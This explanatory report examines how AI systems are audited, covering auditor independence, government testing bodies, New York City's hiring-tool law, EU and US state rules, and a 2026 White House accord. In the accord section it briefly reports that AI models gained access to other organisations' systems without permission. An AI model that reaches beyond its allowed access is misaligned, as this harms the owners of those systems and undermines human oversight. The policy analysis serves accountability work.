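Short and colleagues also found that teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations if one of their members had audited the supplier before, even after accounting for suppliers' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Teams with more experienced or better-trained members found more violations. Auditors seem to become more skilled with experience but more lenient with suppliers they know.

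Regulators of company accounts have tried to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with their clients by making them rotate. The European Union requires large listed companies, banks and insurers, among others, to change audit firms, normally after at most ten years, and to change the lead audit partner within seven. The United States requires only a change of partner, every five years. Supporters expect a new auditor to notice problems the previous one had stopped seeing, while opponents argue that new auditors miss errors because they do not yet understand the client.

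*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies. Positive and negative findings were roughly balanced until 2015, and positive ones have been slightly more common since, but the results depend on the country, the method and the type of rotation. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz) studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. It found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped.

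This evidence is too weak to justify making frontier AI developers change audit firms often, since so few firms could take over. Rotating only the lead auditor would lose less knowledge than changing firms.

### Who audits AI now

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them. They recommended that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited.

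One audit from that period involved Pymetrics, which sells hiring software. The auditors called it a "cooperative audit" and let Pymetrics help frame the questions. Raji, Xu and colleagues think this compromised the auditors' independence, and say the contract also restricted what the auditors could share. Some cooperation is useful because a company can explain what its software does and where its records are. But if the company also helps choose the questions, a good result may mean only that it knew which ones it could pass. To judge the result, a reader would need to know which questions the auditors first proposed and which they dropped.

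Brundage's co-authors on the 2026 proposal for company-wide audits come from many of the organisations now involved in frontier AI auditing. They include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the product-testing company UL Solutions, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Some of these organisations would gain work if audits became common, so they have an interest in the case for auditing, though the contributors did not sign on behalf of their employers.

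According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share non-public information with outside assessors usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether the developer paid the assessor or could have blocked an unwelcome finding. Even an assessor that charges nothing may depend on the developer for access to the next model.

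Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These rules would make the developer's influence easier to see but would not remove it.

### Government testers

Government institutes do not need developers as paying clients, but they can come under political pressure. The US testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials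 to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology policy director and the national cyber director.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

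Neither report describes the White House changing a finding, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders would struggle to notice interference. The centre also lacks a permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may be good policy, but a tester whose budget depends partly on lobbying by a company it audits should disclose that relationship too.

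The UK AI Security Institute published its December tests of OpenAI's models and disclosed a set-up error that had helped the models. This lets readers judge the work, though the institute still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a model before release. A government tester is better protected if the law gives it a fixed budget, a leader whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and a duty to publish.

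### Changing the incentives

Raji, Xu and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay the fee. A reform in Gujarat is good evidence that such changes can work as part of a package, at modest cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

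AI audits could cost far more. For comparison, Raji, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. A start-up that sells a hiring tool could not afford that much. A central fund could charge companies according to their size, so that a small vendor would not need to buy the cheapest audit.

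The shortage of experts is harder to solve. In the trial's first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw from. Choosing randomly among a handful of frontier auditors, some with ties to the developer, would not offer much protection. A regulator could instead choose from a list of qualified teams, or combine specialists from several organisations. Until there are more auditors, it might let the developer propose one but keep the power to refuse, which would at least make it harder for the developer to choose a lenient one.

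Accreditation could help the field grow without lowering standards. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for government licensing is weaker. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers have had mixed results on whether it improves quality, and it tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Raji, Xu and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, and would open it to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. But certification was not enough in Gujarat, so someone still needs to check accredited auditors' work afterwards.

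The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, oversees the auditors of US public companies' accounts. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite research finding that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

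Standards are the weak point of this plan. A rule written for one generation of models may be out of date before the government approves it. Very detailed rules can turn an audit into a checklist exercise, while vague ones let companies pick the auditor who interprets them most leniently. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods, and an overseer that can innovate as fast as private companies do. It is doubtful that the overseer could move that fast if it needs government approval, and the troubles at CAISI suggest that it would also need protection from politicians.

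The overseer could start work without complete standards. It could require auditors to keep their test inputs and developers to keep the exact version of the system that was tested, then have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. This would catch careless or invented results. It would not reveal that the auditor had agreed to run the wrong tests, so the overseer would also have to review the scope of each audit before it began.

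Another option is for the auditor to work for a client that wants to hear about problems, such as an insurer that has to pay for AI accidents and so loses money if the audit is too lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Brundage and colleagues would strengthen insurers' role by having governments buy AI only from frontier companies that have explicit insurance cover for AI risks.

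However, insurers may not want the job, and some have asked governments to rule on whether they can exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers also have no financial stake in losses above a policy's limit. If a policy pays out no more than $100 million, the insurer loses as much from a $100 million accident as from a $10 billion one, and has little reason to pay an auditor to find out which is more likely.

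## What laws and agreements require, and when audits mislead

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that inadequate audits can give false assurance that a company follows laws and norms, and so help to excuse the harm they are supposed to prevent. They called this audit-washing, after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. It can happen without anyone lying, because an auditor can correctly answer a narrow question and readers can take the answer to cover a much broader one. An insurer can ask to read the full audit, but a job applicant usually sees only a sentence about it, often written by the company that paid for it.

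### How a sound audit becomes a misleading claim

In January 2021, HireVue, which sells hiring tools, announced the results of the ORCAA audit discussed earlier, quoting the auditor's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected in Fast Company that it covered only one use, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. The audit did not examine HireVue's facial analysis, which critics had attacked and the company was dropping. The narrow scope was not a fault in itself, but the announcement let readers apply the result to the whole product line.

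In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. In 2019 a three-person panel engaged by Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, tested the company's product on 834 federal and state legislators. The panel reported 100 percent accuracy and said it had used the same basic method as the ACLU.

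The ACLU rejected the comparison between Clearview's test and its own. The ACLU had measured how often the software would pick out an innocent person when the right person was not in the database. Clearview searched billions of images from the web, where pictures of legislators are easy to find, so its test mostly measured whether the software could find someone who was in the database. Software can do that perfectly and still match an innocent person when the police search for someone who is not in the database.

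An audit can also mislead because it has no standard the company could fail, or because it is out of date. For example, a vendor may retrain its tool a week after the audit and keep citing the report for a year.

Accountants have long called the tendency to read too much into an audit the expectations gap. Auditors of company accounts offer reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but many people take a clean opinion to mean that the company is well run or that nobody there is committing fraud. In a 1993 study, Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts: the public expects things no auditor could deliver, the standards require less than the public could reasonably expect, and some auditors don't meet the standards. Clearer reports can reduce the first problem, but the second requires better standards and the third requires someone to check the auditors.

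The gap is probably wider for AI, since few readers know what an AI audit normally covers. "Independently audited for bias" could mean only that an auditor calculated one ratio from last year's applicants.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

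The main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 20 percent of women and 30 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability.

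Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has done what Local Law 144 requires and may keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the figure could help an applicant who sues.

A ratio is also hard to interpret without the number of applicants. If 100 women and 100 men applied, a gap as large as that between selection rates of 20 and 30 percent would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the tool treated them alike. With 1,000 of each, such a gap would very rarely arise by chance. Pooling data can hide a problem. Suppose one employer's tool selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, while another employer's version selects 40 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. Together they select 60 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men,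 a ratio of 1. The city's rules allow audits that combine several employers' data, on certain conditions, so a woman applying to the first employer could read an audit that shows no disparity even though that employer's tool selects women less often than men.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

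The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have one that falls outside the rules, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It makes the law almost impossible for the public to monitor, which may be worse than a measurable rate of violations.

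The city has more power to investigate but has made little use of it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

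Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer with a bad ratio may still risk the penalties rather than publish evidence that could support a discrimination lawsuit.

### What other laws demand

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a stronger audit duty, though it covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whose recommendation systems are often AI. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor may not have sold it other services in the previous year, may not audit it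 for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a "conformity assessment", but they do it themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring. The term can therefore suggest more outside checking than the Act requires. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, particularly if the provider has not followed recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for the listed uses applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

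For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce serious risks, but not to hire an auditor. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also means companies can go without outside evaluation because of the shortage.

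California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says this approach trusts companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen the network of people able to do such checks. New York's amended RAISE Act, which follows the same template according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), does not require audits either.

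In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to pass a law requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience working with frontier safety experts, and can see whatever unredacted material the audit reasonably requires. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive files on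 the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess internal controls, and disclose the methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

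The law requires each developer to write a framework that defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following that framework. A developer can fail the audit, but it sets much of the standard itself. A developer that sets a high threshold and respects it could get a clean report, while a stricter one that misses one of its own deadlines could get a worse report.

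Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois law's audits as "examining model risks and mitigations". Auditors will have to look at how the company handles both, but the law does not require them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Rule | Outside check | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Audit within a year before use | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity, with no pass mark |
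| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly audit | A large platform's duties under the Act |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | None; the provider assesses itself | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Serious risks from a model |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Not applicable |
| Illinois | Yearly audit from 2028 | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework |

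Penalties also vary widely. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, and the largest developers earn far more than $500 million. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or $30 million for the same company.

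### The White House accord

The United States has a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently gained access to other organisations' systems without permission, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to such failures.

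The text, much of which appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
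2. An internal team that checks those controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Mascellino (2026), the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

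The September text had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would set up an internal safety team, engage an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. The December list includes SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

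So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that the auditor will use. This could help if the auditor can point out a weak standard before the board adopts it, but it could also let the company write standards it already knows it can meet. The phrase "as intended" has the same weakness as the Illinois framework, because an alarm that goes off only in extreme cases is operating as intended if the company set it that way.

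Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise without any findings for years. The Illinois text has a milder version of this gap. It requires a developer to retain an auditor annually and to publish soon after receiving the report, but sets no date for the auditor to deliver it.

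The accord also does not say who qualifies as an auditor or what "independent" means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company could gain from the rules on qualifications and accreditation that she recommends. But she is right about the gap, since the third layer defines neither term. The words "auditor or evaluator" could cover a laboratory that runs a few model tests and never looks at the controls around the model.

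The companies could fill some of these gaps in their contracts without waiting for Congress. Signatories large enough to be covered by the Illinois law will need an audit under it from 2028, and could adopt its rules on conflicts of interest, access and publication now. They could also set a delivery date and require a new check after a major change to a model. Desai describes a product from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that combines a security examination with retests of AI agents every quarter, rather than after a major change.

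### Is a weak audit better than none?

Critics worry that weak audits take the place of stronger measures. A company can point to its auditor when a journalist or a legislator asks for more, and customers may take fewer precautions. Good auditors also lose business if a cheap, lenient audit satisfies the same rule. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

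Supporters reply that auditors need clients and practice before anyone can hold them to high standards, and that governments can tighten a scheme once it exists. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start.

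Past reforms give some support to each side. Gujarat built its reformed pollution audits on a system that already had auditors, report forms and a regulator, but the state had unreliable audits for almost two decades before it extended the reform. The United States tightened its oversight of financial auditors only after Enron collapsed. Slow fixes to an audit system are tolerable for a hiring tool if applicants can still sue, but much less so for the risks in the Illinois law, which defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

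Local Law 144 is weak, but it requires publication, so students could count the missing reports and the Comptroller could compare the city's findings with its own. The accord, as reported, does not require anyone to publish what the outside auditors find. If the auditors report only to the company and its board, they may gain experience, but outsiders will have little evidence for deciding which requirements to tighten.

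A weak federal scheme could also displace a stronger state one. The Illinois text lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. The accord in its present form would not meet that condition. Congress could override the state law anyway, and some members have already tried to block state AI rules.
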